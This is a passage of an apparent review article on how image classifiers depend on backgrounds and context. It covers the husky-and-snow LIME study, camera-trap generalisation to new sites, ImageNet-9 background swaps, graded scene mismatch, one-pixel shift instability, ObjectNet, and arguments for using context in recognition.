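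Another possible cause is specific to detectors, which propose many overlapping boxes and then discard those that overlap a box with a higher confidence score. If the elephant hides part of an object, the score of that object's box may fall, so that it no longer suppresses a neighbouring box, which then appears in the output. A chain of such changes could affect an object some distance from the elephant.

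One small experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues does show surroundings influencing a label. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. With random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The experiment used a single picture, and random noise is itself an unnatural background. The next section describes controlled background swaps on thousands of images, which give better evidence of how much surroundings affect labels.

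### Huskies, wolves and snow

The cause of the best-known background shortcut is certain because the researchers introduced it deliberately. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice that it relied on the wrong feature.

The researchers chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to choose between two classes, on the output of an early layer of Google's Inception network. This output carries simple information such as colours and edges. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

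In the experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky on snow a "wolf" and one wolf without snow a "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart.

The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduces. LIME hides different parts of a picture, records how the prediction changes, and marks the parts that contributed most to it. Afterward, the students answered the same questions again.

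| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of these fairly expert students were willing to trust a classifier that ignored the animal, even after seeing two revealing mistakes. The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing any explanations, so some students might have thought of the snow just by looking again.

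The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces a snow detector. A classifier trained on 20 photographs in which snow perfectly separates the classes gains little from using other features. But the example does show that a person can look at mostly correct predictions and miss the rule behind them.

*LIMEtree* (2020) later cast doubt on the importance of snow in the husky picture. LIME often hides a region by filling it with its average colour, and *LIMEtree* points out that snow filled in this way still looks like snow, so the test may not remove it. This is a fair warning about the method, but the model it tested could name dog breeds such as "Siberian husky" and "chihuahua", so it was not the two-class classifier of 2016. The evidence that the earlier classifier used snow also includes its training photographs and its answers on the other 60 photographs.

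### New camera-trap sites in 2025 and 2026

*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that before 2018, most automatic systems for camera traps had been trained and tested at the same locations. The yearly iWildCam competitions from 2018 to 2021 took their training and test images from different cameras, and testing at unseen locations is now common. The field has also adopted the two-step approach that the detection results suggested, in which a general detector, usually MegaDetector, finds the animal and a separate classifier identifies it from the cropped image. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife models, calls such a detector the standard first stage.

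On the 2018 dataset, the gap between known and new locations has narrowed. The best model that Santamaria and colleagues trained on it was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to camera traps. It misclassified 8.30 per cent of crops at known locations and 15.53 per cent at new ones, compared with 8.1 and 19.6 per cent for the 2018 classifier on crops. The comparison is approximate because MegaDetector selected the newer crops, but it suggests that almost all of the progress came at new locations, where the error rate is still nearly twice as high.

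The abstract of *WildIng* reports a much larger fall in accuracy for a different model, from 84.77 to 16.17 per cent. That model was trained on pictures taken in African savanna and tested on pictures of animals in the American Southwest. The animals and the list of classes changed along with the backgrounds, so the fall can't be attributed to the backgrounds alone.

Some places remain difficult for every model tried. For *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped images of animals from three regions of Japan, about three quarters of them taken in infrared at night. They trained on two regions and tested on the third. Four networks were each 16 to 27 percentage points less accurate in Wakayama than their average in the other two regions. Wakayama also remained the hardest region with several training methods designed for such changes, which a later section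 covers.

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data and does not depend on the network. The ranking of the regions did not depend on the network, but the scores varied widely with it. In Wakayama, a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 reached 80.3 per cent, while one on top of BioCLIP, a network specialised in living things, reached 59.3 per cent. The regions also differ in their mix of species, not only in background. Sika deer and wild boar dominate the pictures from Wakayama, and raccoon dogs dominate those from Mie. The BioCLIP-based classifier labelled some hares, boars and raccoon dogs in Wakayama "sika deer" with a confidence of 0.97 or more.

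Results from Africa are more encouraging. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) compares four systems on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from the projects that supplied the regional training data. DeepFaune-SSA, which combines MegaDetector with a classifier trained on 52,292 regional images, identified the species correctly in 90.1 per cent of the pictures. Its accuracy was between 89 and 92 per cent in savanna, desert and woodland, which suggests that it does not depend on the background of any one habitat.

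SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 65 million images from around the world, scored only 53.0 per cent. Most of that difference arose because the scoring counted answers broader than a species, such as "bovidae family", as wrong, since they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. When SpeciesNet did name a species, it was right 93.6 per cent of the time.

Two other systems, both YOLO models, find and name animals in a single step. They learned from the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA but scored only about 55 per cent, mainly because they found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures. This fits the case for separating finding from naming, though DeepFaune-SSA also had the advantage of using DINOv3, a large pretrained network.

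An average over many cameras can hide large differences between sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a successor to BioCLIP that can distinguish more than 800,000 species, on cropped images of animals from 546 camera traps. The model had a list of the species present at each trap but no training on images from that trap. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90 per cent at 161 traps and between 50 and 80 per cent at 162.

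Retraining a model on a site's own pictures can make it less accurate there. At 20 representative camera traps, Jeon and colleagues retrained the model on all the pictures collected so far and tested it on those from the following period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. The two most common classes make up about 71 per cent of the pictures at a typical trap, so the model has few examples of anything else. The vegetation and the mix of animals also change from one period to the next. A method that updated fewer weights and corrected for the rarity of some species raised the average to 82.2 per cent.

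Before setting up a camera at a new site, an ecologist would like to know whether a model will work there. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's average confidence on a site's pictures. Confidence and accuracy were moderately correlated, but many sites didn't fit the pattern, so the ecologist still has to label some pictures from the new site to check the model's accuracy.

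## How much does a classifier use the background, and how much the object?

Image classifiers recognise most objects from the object itself, but their accuracy also depends on the background. In 2020, a standard ResNet-50 was 6 percentage points less accurate with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the object's own class. The difference was 14 points for a ResNet-50 trained on only nine broad classes. To measure this, researchers have to separate the object from its background, and every way of doing so also changes the image in other ways.

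### Training on pictures without the object

ImageNet marks the object with a bounding box, a rectangle around it, in about 540,000 training photographs and all 50,000 validation photographs. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, used these boxes to make two new versions of the dataset. One shows only backgrounds, with every pixel inside the boxes set to black. The other shows only objects, cropped to the boxes. They trained one AlexNet on each version and another on whole photographs, then tested each network on all three kinds of picture. The top-1 accuracies on the 1,000 ImageNet classes were these:

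| Trained on | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects only | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The network trained on backgrounds named the missing object correctly in 14.41 per cent of the pictures, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing, so backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. The network trained on whole photographs was right for only 3.83 per cent of the same pictures. This doesn't show that it ignored backgrounds, because the large black rectangles were unfamiliar to it and could have disrupted its predictions.

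The rectangles also make the 14.41 per cent hard to interpret, because they show the size and proportions of the object. A tall, narrow rectangle is more likely to hide a bottle than a car. A network trained on these pictures could learn such differences, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the background.

Zhu and colleagues also merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and asked volunteers to identify the objects in a sample of pictures. When the object was hidden, the volunteers were right 18.36 per cent of the time, and a network trained on backgrounds was right 41.65 per cent of the time. When only the object was visible, the volunteers were right 81.25 per cent of the time, and a network trained on objects was right 75.32 per cent of the time. Practice may explain part of the background network's lead, because it had trained on almost 290,000 pictures with the object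 blacked out, while the volunteers were only familiar with the classes.

Adding the outputs of the background network to those of the object network raised accuracy on the 1,000 classes from 60.82 to only 61.75 per cent. A network that is given the object's exact location therefore gains little from the background. An ordinary network may still use the background, because training reinforces any feature that separates the classes.

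### How ImageNet-9 separates object and background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset that shows the same objects on different backgrounds. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. They used broad classes because the original classes had too few photographs with bounding boxes. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

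They then made seven altered versions of these images. For two, they removed everything inside the bounding box. For the other five, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that traces the object's outline. They checked the test images by hand and discarded those with very bad outlines or much of the original background left in the cut-out.

| Version | Object | Background | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
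| ONLY-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Background, plus the size and proportions of the box |
| ONLY-BG-T | Rectangle covered with background | Unchanged | Background without a black patch |
| NO-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background plus the object's outline |
| ONLY-FG | Unchanged | Black | Object alone |
| MIXED-SAME | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | Object with a background that fits its class |
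| MIXED-RAND | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | Object with an uninformative background |
| MIXED-NEXT | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order | Object with a consistently misleading background |

To make ONLY-BG-T, Xiao and colleagues take the largest strip of background beside the box and repeat it until it covers the hole. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because the network might learn to repair a damaged flower by putting an insect on it. The three mixed versions take their new backgrounds from the ONLY-BG-T images.

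### The background gap

The background gap is the accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus the accuracy on MIXED-RAND. Xiao and colleagues measured it for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and for another trained on an enlarged set of photographs from the nine classes, including some without bounding boxes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
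| MIXED-SAME | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| MIXED-RAND | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Comparing accuracy on MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND images leaves mainly the effect of the background's class, because both versions have the same defects. In either one, the cut-out object may have rough edges or carry traces of its old scene. The original images lack these defects, so subtracting MIXED-RAND accuracy from accuracy on the originals would include the defects' effect as well. That subtraction gives 19.9 and 20.7 points for the two networks, which would make them seem almost equally dependent on the background.

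With these other changes, the ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points between the original images and MIXED-SAME, more than twice its background gap, while the other network lost 6.4. Cutting and pasting may not explain all of this loss. The bird class combines 52 ImageNet classes, so MIXED-SAME can put a seabird on a woodland bird's background. A network that has learned to link particular birds with particular habitats may lose accuracy on such images, and the background gap doesn't include that loss.

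Even with this control, the gap may be too large, because a damaged object is harder to recognise and the network may rely on the background more than it would in an ordinary photograph. The gap may also be too small if the cut-out keeps traces of the original scene, since these help the network on MIXED-RAND images as well.

Xiao and colleagues tested ten networks. The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for the five trained on ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for the five trained on the nine classes. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps (see the next section).

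The breadth of the nine classes seems to explain only a small part of the larger gaps. Broad classes could encourage a network to use the background, because the background often distinguishes a dog from a fish, whereas two breeds of dog appear in similar places and the network has to use the dog itself. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same images divided into between 9 and 144 classes. With 144 classes the gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with 9. Adding more training images from the same classes hardly changed the gap, so they leave open why training on all of ImageNet gives a smaller one. Training on MIXED-RAND images almost closed the gap, and a later section covers the methods that followed from this result.

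### How much the background alone reveals

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on each of the three versions without an object. These networks classified 42 to 49 per cent of the original test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing among nine classes. The paper gives a range of around 40 to 50 per cent for both the original images and test images altered in the same way as the training images, but the network trained on NO-FG images reached 70.9 per cent on new images of that kind. NO-FG images still contain the object's silhouette, so this higher score doesn't measure the background alone.

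The size of the removed box also gives information about the class. A network trained on objects against black, without natural backgrounds, still scored about 23 per cent on the two versions with the whole box removed. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the box. A network trained on MIXED-RAND images scored about 15 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. A network trained on images with removed boxes could learn more from their size, so it could score above 23 per cent from box size alone. But box size can't easily explain the scores of 42 to 49 per cent on the original images, because those have no removed box.

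### How often does a correct answer need the background?

Xiao and colleagues compared a network's predictions for three versions of each test image: the original, the object on a random background (MIXED-RAND), and the background without the object (ONLY-BG-T). They classed the background as required for about 35 per cent of the images, because the network was right about the original but wrong about the object on a random background. The original background misled the network in only about 3 per cent of the images, where the network recognised the same object on a random background.

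The 35 per cent also includes the effects of cutting and pasting, so "required" is too strong a word. The network, trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set, scored 85.95 per cent on the original images, 73.80 per cent on MIXED-SAME and 53.58 per cent on MIXED-RAND. It therefore lost about 12 of the 32 points between the original images and MIXED-RAND even when the background came from the right class. In some of the images that make up the 35 per cent, the network probably failed because the cut-out was damaged, not because it lacked a suitable background.

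The figure also depends on the amount of training data. When the network was trained on the enlarged set, which has about four times as many images, its accuracy was only 20.7 points lower on MIXED-RAND than on the original images.

### What the 87.5 per cent means

The most striking figure in *Noise or Signal* is that backgrounds chosen to cause errors can fool a network on 87.5 per cent of images. For this test, Xiao and colleagues combined each object with many backgrounds from other classes. An object counts as vulnerable if at least one background makes the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. If o is an object, b a background from another class and f the classifier, and the square brackets mean the same as in the consistency formula, then

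share of vulnerable objects = average over o of the maximum over b of [f(o on b) = class of b]

Taking the maximum makes this a worst-case measure, like the search for the most harmful shift. With a large pool of backgrounds, the share of objects misclassified can be high even if each background rarely causes an error. Suppose there are 2,000 backgrounds, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making the network misclassify a given object. At least one background would then cause an error for about 86 per cent of the objects.

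On average, the real backgrounds were more harmful than that. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes label 52 per cent of the objects from other classes as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often. For 66.55 per cent of these objects, at least one insect background caused this error. With one random background per object, the same kind of network misclassified about 24.4 per cent of the images, and some of those errors had causes other than the background. The 87.5 per cent figure is relevant if an opponent can choose the background, but it doesn't predict how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use.

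### Other ways to change the background

Researchers can also test reliance on the background without pasting anything. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used object outlines for about 26,000 images in ten classes to add noise to either the object or its background. This keeps the object in its own scene at its original size, but the noise is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph.

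Testers can also keep pasted images but grade their quality. The *ImageNet-BG* toolkit, described by Piekarek (2025), sorts more than 400,000 images into grades from "bad" to "very good", so testers can leave out the poor ones.

### Objects at graded distances from their usual scenes

MIXED-RAND groups all unsuitable backgrounds together, although a duck on a goose's pond is less out of place than a duck in a kitchen. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes as the mismatch between object and background grows. They tested 35 networks with public weights, including ResNets and other convolutional networks, vision transformers, and one version of CLIP. The papers introducing these networks appeared between 2016 and 2023, so the results may not apply to the large vision-language models of 2026, which a later section covers.

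Bersch and colleagues started with ImageNet validation photographs whose objects are outlined in another dataset. They used software to remove the objects and fill the holes with plausible content, repeating this step where necessary, and kept the 1,137 empty scenes that passed inspection. They then pasted objects from 918 classes at random positions into 260 of these scenes, which gave 953,862 test images.

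They also placed the cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs, with little difference between the three backgrounds. The networks therefore recognised most objects without any natural surroundings. The drop may overstate the background's contribution, because this comparison has no equivalent of MIXED-SAME to allow for imperfect cut-outs.

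On the empty scenes, six representative networks named the missing object correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, out of 1,000 classes. AlexNet, trained on whole photographs, was correct on 3.83 per cent of Zhu and colleagues' blacked-out pictures. Newer networks and more natural-looking holes may both have contributed to the higher figure. About a quarter of the six networks' wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 3 per cent when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels.

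### Measuring the mismatch

To grade the mismatch, Bersch and colleagues compared the class of the pasted object with the class of the object that was originally in the scene. In a classifier's last layer, each class has its own list of weights, which determines how much each feature counts towards that class. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for classes i and j, the distance between the classes is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

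The dot means multiplying the matching weights and adding the products, and ‖u‖ is the norm of the list u. For example, the distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, while the distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 1. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked the classes for each scene from nearest to farthest.

Their main result is that average accuracy falls steadily as this distance grows. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the 25 farthest classes than on the 25 nearest, depending on the network, with an average drop of 14.5 points. All 35 networks showed this trend, even CLIP, which was trained on captions.

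The objects' size, position and similar properties hardly varied with distance, so they probably explain little of this decline. When Bersch and colleagues also allowed for the average difficulty of each scene and each cut-out, the decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so about a third of it may reflect differences in difficulty. Allowing for visible edges around the pasted objects made almost no further difference.

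The trend is an average and doesn't hold for every scene. In 76 of the 260 scenes, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Scenes with roads, rooms or other human surroundings were more common in this group, while most of the scenes where accuracy fell strongly were natural. Bersch and colleagues suggest that human surroundings contain a wider range of objects, so fewer things look out of place there, but they did not test this explanation.

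### Does the result depend on the measure of distance?

The experiment may be circular, because it uses distances taken from classifiers to predict the errors of classifiers. Two checks make this less worrying. The decline averaged 13.3 points in 21 networks from families that had not contributed to the distance measure. It averaged 12.0 points across all 35 networks when Bersch and colleagues took the distances from new classification layers that they had trained on top of three other pretrained networks.

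Accuracy did not decline steadily under other measures of similarity. When Bersch and colleagues compared the classes by their names, using CLIP's text encoder, average accuracy fell at first but ended higher than it began. It also fell and then rose when they counted the steps between classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, or compared photographs of the classes using DINOv2's features. The term "semantic distance" in the paper's title is therefore somewhat broader than the result supports. Accuracy declines steadily when distance reflects how networks separate the ImageNet classes, but may not when it reflects how closely related people would judge two things to be.

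### Errors despite finding the object

Bersch and colleagues also examined how ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches, processed 75,000 of the pasted images. They applied the final classification step to each patch separately to see which class it supported. In some of the images that the network misclassified, many patches supported the correct class. The correct class was among the network's top five in 98.7 per cent of these cases.

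They then tried a rule that replaces the top answer with the second one when the two scores are close, the patches supporting the second answer lie closer together, and the two classes are not too similar. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Together with corrections of other errors, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the gain could be smaller on new images because they chose the rule's settings using the same 75,000 images. Most of the accuracy lost at greater distances came from a different kind of error, in which few patches supported the correct class.

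## What do these failures show about the gap between accuracy and robustness?

A classifier can have a high test score and still be sensitive to shifts and backgrounds, because accuracy is an average and doesn't show which predictions change. More accurate classifiers tend to be more stable under shifts and less easily misled by backgrounds, but there are exceptions, and two classifiers with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in robustness.

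### How an average hides both failures

Suppose that 95 per cent of the images in a test set show objects in their usual surroundings. A classifier labels 97 per cent of these correctly, but only 60 per cent of the rest. Its accuracy on the whole set is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.15%

Suppose a classifier is right on 97 per cent of images with usual backgrounds and 60 per cent of images with unusual ones. On a test where 5 per cent of the backgrounds are unusual, its average accuracy is 95.15 per cent. A second classifier that is right 95.15 per cent of the time on both kinds of image would get the same score. If half the backgrounds were unusual, the first classifier's accuracy would drop to 78.5 per cent, while the second's would stay at 95.15 per cent. The average also gives developers little reason to fix the first classifier's weakness. Raising its accuracy on unusual backgrounds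 from 60 to 70 per cent would add only half a point to the original test score, and they could gain as much by improving slightly on the usual ones.

With shifts, the problem is that gains and losses cancel out. Suppose that accuracy is 76 per cent both before and after a shift. Perhaps no prediction changed. But it is also possible that the 24 per cent of images the classifier had got wrong all became right, while another 24 per cent went from right to wrong. In that case 48 per cent of the predictions changed. The share can't be higher, because the remaining 52 per cent are right both times and so have the same label both times. If accuracy is A before the shift and B after it, then in general

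|A − B| ≤ share of changed predictions ≤ (1 − A) + (1 − B)

Engstrom and colleagues found that a random shift of up to 24 pixels lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.96 to 73.24 per cent. These two figures are consistent with anywhere from 2.72 to 50.80 per cent of predictions having changed. A tester has to compare the predictions image by image to find the actual share.

As a classifier's accuracy rises, the maximum share of its predictions that a shift can change falls. A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time before and after a shift can have changed at most 4 per cent of its predictions. Some link between accuracy and stability therefore follows from arithmetic, at least on the test images.

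### Are more accurate classifiers more robust?

Xiao and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on the altered ImageNet-9 images. The table lists the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, from least to most accurate, starting with MobileNet-v3s, EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Background alone (ONLY-BG-T) | Object on a random background (MIXED-RAND) | Background gap |
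|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 77.6% | 7.8 points |

More accurate networks tend to get more information from a background with no object in it, but they are misled less by a background that doesn't match the object. From the least to the most accurate network, accuracy rose by about 5 points on backgrounds alone and by more than 21 points on objects with random backgrounds. The five networks trained only on the nine broad classes followed the same pattern. Their accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5 to 45.7 per cent, while the background gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points.

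These two trends can occur together. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each label, and that in a picture of a dog in front of a pond, the animal gives 3 points for "dog" and the water gives 2 for "fish". "Dog" wins by one point. A better network might get 6 points for "dog" from the animal and 3 for "fish" from the water. It would be better at guessing "fish" from an empty pond, but "dog" would now win by three points in the original picture.

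Xiao and colleagues give two possible reasons why networks keep getting better at classifying images from backgrounds alone. The networks may need backgrounds to reach their accuracy, or something in the training or architecture may favour background features even where they aren't needed. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Xiao and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that networks may be able to ignore backgrounds without losing accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. However, the network they trained on MIXED-RAND images depended far less on backgrounds but was also less accurate on the original photographs.

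The trend is too weak to help someone choose between two similar networks. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are 0.4 points apart on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-b0's background gap is twice as large. The most accurate of the five networks also has a larger gap than ResNet-50.

Among later models, too, the more accurate ones tend to have more stable labels, but the alias-free ConvNext is an exception. In Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel test, it made over one and a half times as many errors as DINOv2, but a random shift changed fewer than 1 per cent of its predictions, less than half DINOv2's rate. An architecture designed for stability can therefore be stable without being especially accurate.

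The older evidence pointed the other way, since VGG16 seemed steadier than more accurate networks. But that finding depends on which copy of each network one tests. Azulay and Weiss tested VGG16 and ResNet50 from both Keras and PyTorch, which supply separately trained versions. A one-pixel shift changed the top prediction this often:

| Protocol | VGG16, Keras | ResNet50, Keras | VGG16, PyTorch | ResNet50, PyTorch |
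|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted crop | 5% | 14% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Small picture on black | 11% | 29% | 18% | 20% |

With the Keras versions, ResNet50's prediction changed nearly three times as often as VGG16's. With the PyTorch versions, the two networks' predictions changed almost equally often, and the difference between the Keras and PyTorch versions of ResNet50 was far larger than the difference between PyTorch's ResNet50 and VGG16. Details of training or software evidently have a large effect, so these results are weak evidence that higher accuracy made networks less stable.

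In a much larger comparison, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) summarises the results as showing that higher accuracy sometimes explains higher robustness, so a fair comparison of robustness has to account for accuracy. Larger and more varied training sets narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered test conditions but did not close it. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes only weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. This is a reason to be cautious about results from pasted backgrounds and cyclic shifts, and to test classifiers on real photographs of objects in unusual settings.

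### ObjectNet: unusual photographs of ordinary things

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built the *ObjectNet* (2019) test set by paying online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions specified which object to photograph and randomly varied the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

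ObjectNet's images are easier than ImageNet's in one respect, because most of the objects are unobstructed and near the centre. Barbu and colleagues released no training set and forbade anyone to adjust a model's weights on the images. They also put a one-pixel red border around every image so that people could check whether it was in another training set.

Six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual conditions, than on ImageNet. The comparison uses only classes found in both datasets, which are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. By comparison, when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original procedure closely, the best models lost about 11 points on the new pictures. The newer classifiers did better than the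 older ones on both ObjectNet and ImageNet, but the gap between the two scores remained large.

The drop of 40 to 45 points combines the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint, each of which lowered accuracy, so it does not measure dependence on backgrounds alone. Borji also objected that ImageNet photographs usually contain one main object, whereas ObjectNet photographs are often cluttered. A network that has learned from single objects might name another object in the photograph, and the test would count this as a failure to recognise the right one. Top-5 accuracy, which gives a network five guesses, doesn't fully solve the problem, because all five may name other objects in the picture.

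Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran six networks on the crops. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole images. When he ran the whole images through his own code, the improvement was 20 to 30 points. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same code for the crops and the whole images. His scores for whole images were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each test image.

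The effect of cropping varied greatly by class. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88 per cent with whole images to 70.3 per cent with crops. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost all the networks with both whole images and crops, and their pictures mostly show a single pin in someone's hand.

Borji estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, they would still fall at least 15 points short of accuracy on ImageNet. Unusual rotations and viewpoints probably account for much of that remaining gap. As with the camera-trap crops, cropping helps for more than one reason. It removes misleading surroundings and competing objects, and it enlarges the target to a size closer to that in the training pictures.

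Flaws in ObjectNet may explain some of the remaining errors. Borji inspected the images and found that many objects were hard even for a person to recognise, and that some labels were wrong. Barbu and colleagues had reported that people were right about 95 per cent of the time, and TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) describes confusing pictures as rare. But the people tested listed the objects they saw in a scene, which is a different task from putting one label on one object. The classes are also limited to things that workers had at home and could safely move, so ObjectNet can't show how well classifiers recognise cows.

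### Is shift sensitivity a shortcut?

There is a good case for separating shifts of a few pixels from changed backgrounds, although Geirhos and colleagues list them together. Shifts cause failures through aliasing, which comes from the network's stride and doesn't require a misleading cue in the training images. Changing the architecture can also remove the failure without changing the data, as Azulay and Weiss did in a small network by leaving out the subsampling.

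The failure also occurs on in-distribution images, whereas a shortcut should fail only on out-of-distribution ones. Random cropping makes a picture and the same picture shifted by one pixel equally likely to occur in training, so the shifted picture is in distribution. Comparing a classifier's predictions for the two versions of an ordinary test image is therefore enough to reveal the instability. An accuracy score does not measure it because it only counts correct answers.

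The argument for calling this instability a shortcut rests on photographer's bias, the tendency of photographers to centre their subjects and show them close up. A network that has learned to give stable predictions only for centred close-ups of terriers will do well on a test set full of such pictures, but falter when the dog is small and far away. This fits the definition of a shortcut and explains why predictions were least stable for unusual pictures. Geirhos and colleagues count architecture among the factors that determine which rules a network learns, so a fault in the architecture does not by itself rule out a shortcut.

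Borji names reliance on features such as the background as one of the main reasons why networks are vulnerable to shifts and rotations. In a small experiment, he trained three copies of a ResNet-18 on 700 photographs from ten COCO classes. One copy learned from whole images, one from crops, and one from objects cut out and placed on a dark background. The copy trained on cut-outs had the highest accuracy on horizontally shifted test images, and the copy trained on whole images had the lowest. However, the cut-out copy was also more accurate than the whole-image copy on unshifted images (80.3 per cent against 66.9 per cent), so its higher score after a shift need not mean that the shift reduced its accuracy less.

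Photographer's bias also differs from the grass behind cows, which helps to separate cows from other classes. If people photograph terriers and beagles in the same way, a centred position does not separate the two breeds. Anyone who thinks a shortcut must involve a cue that predicts the label will therefore not count photographer's bias as one.

Fine detail may link the two views, shortcut learning and aliasing. Geirhos and colleagues mention patterns that people can barely see but that help networks predict labels. A stride samples this kind of detail too coarsely, so a network that learns to rely on it as a shortcut could have worse aliasing. Neither they nor Azulay and Weiss tested this.

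On current evidence, aliasing explains why a one-pixel shift can change the output at all, and photographer's bias explains which pictures are most affected. "Shortcut" is a reasonable name for photographer's bias but a misleading one for aliasing. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because adding photographs of small, distant dogs to the training data would make predictions for such dogs more stable, but it would not change the subsampling that causes aliasing and would do little for other unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

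Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to be invariant for every possible pattern may lower its accuracy on datasets with a strong photographer's bias. They report no experiment that shows this loss. The architectural fixes raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others.

### Is it an error to use the background?

People also use backgrounds to recognise objects, as Xiao and colleagues note, citing Torralba's *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (2003). They add that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. But they think their networks relied on backgrounds more than people would, since most ImageNet objects are easy to recognise on their own.

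Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, defend context more firmly. They object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a "spurious correlation", because for some classes the object alone is not enough. In one example, CLIP labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46 per cent confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80 per cent. The opposite happened with an apple, which CLIP recognised in the crop with 99 per cent confidence, but it labelled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89 per cent.

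FungiTastic, a dataset of fungus species, provides better evidence than single pictures. A classifier trained on cropped images was right 44.0 per cent of the time, averaged over species. Janouskova and colleagues then adjusted its scores according to how common each species is in the habitat where the mushroom grew, which they took from written records rather than the images. Accuracy rose to 48.2 per cent. Using the month instead raised it to 45.8 per cent. Habitat helps identify a mushroom, and an expert would use it too.

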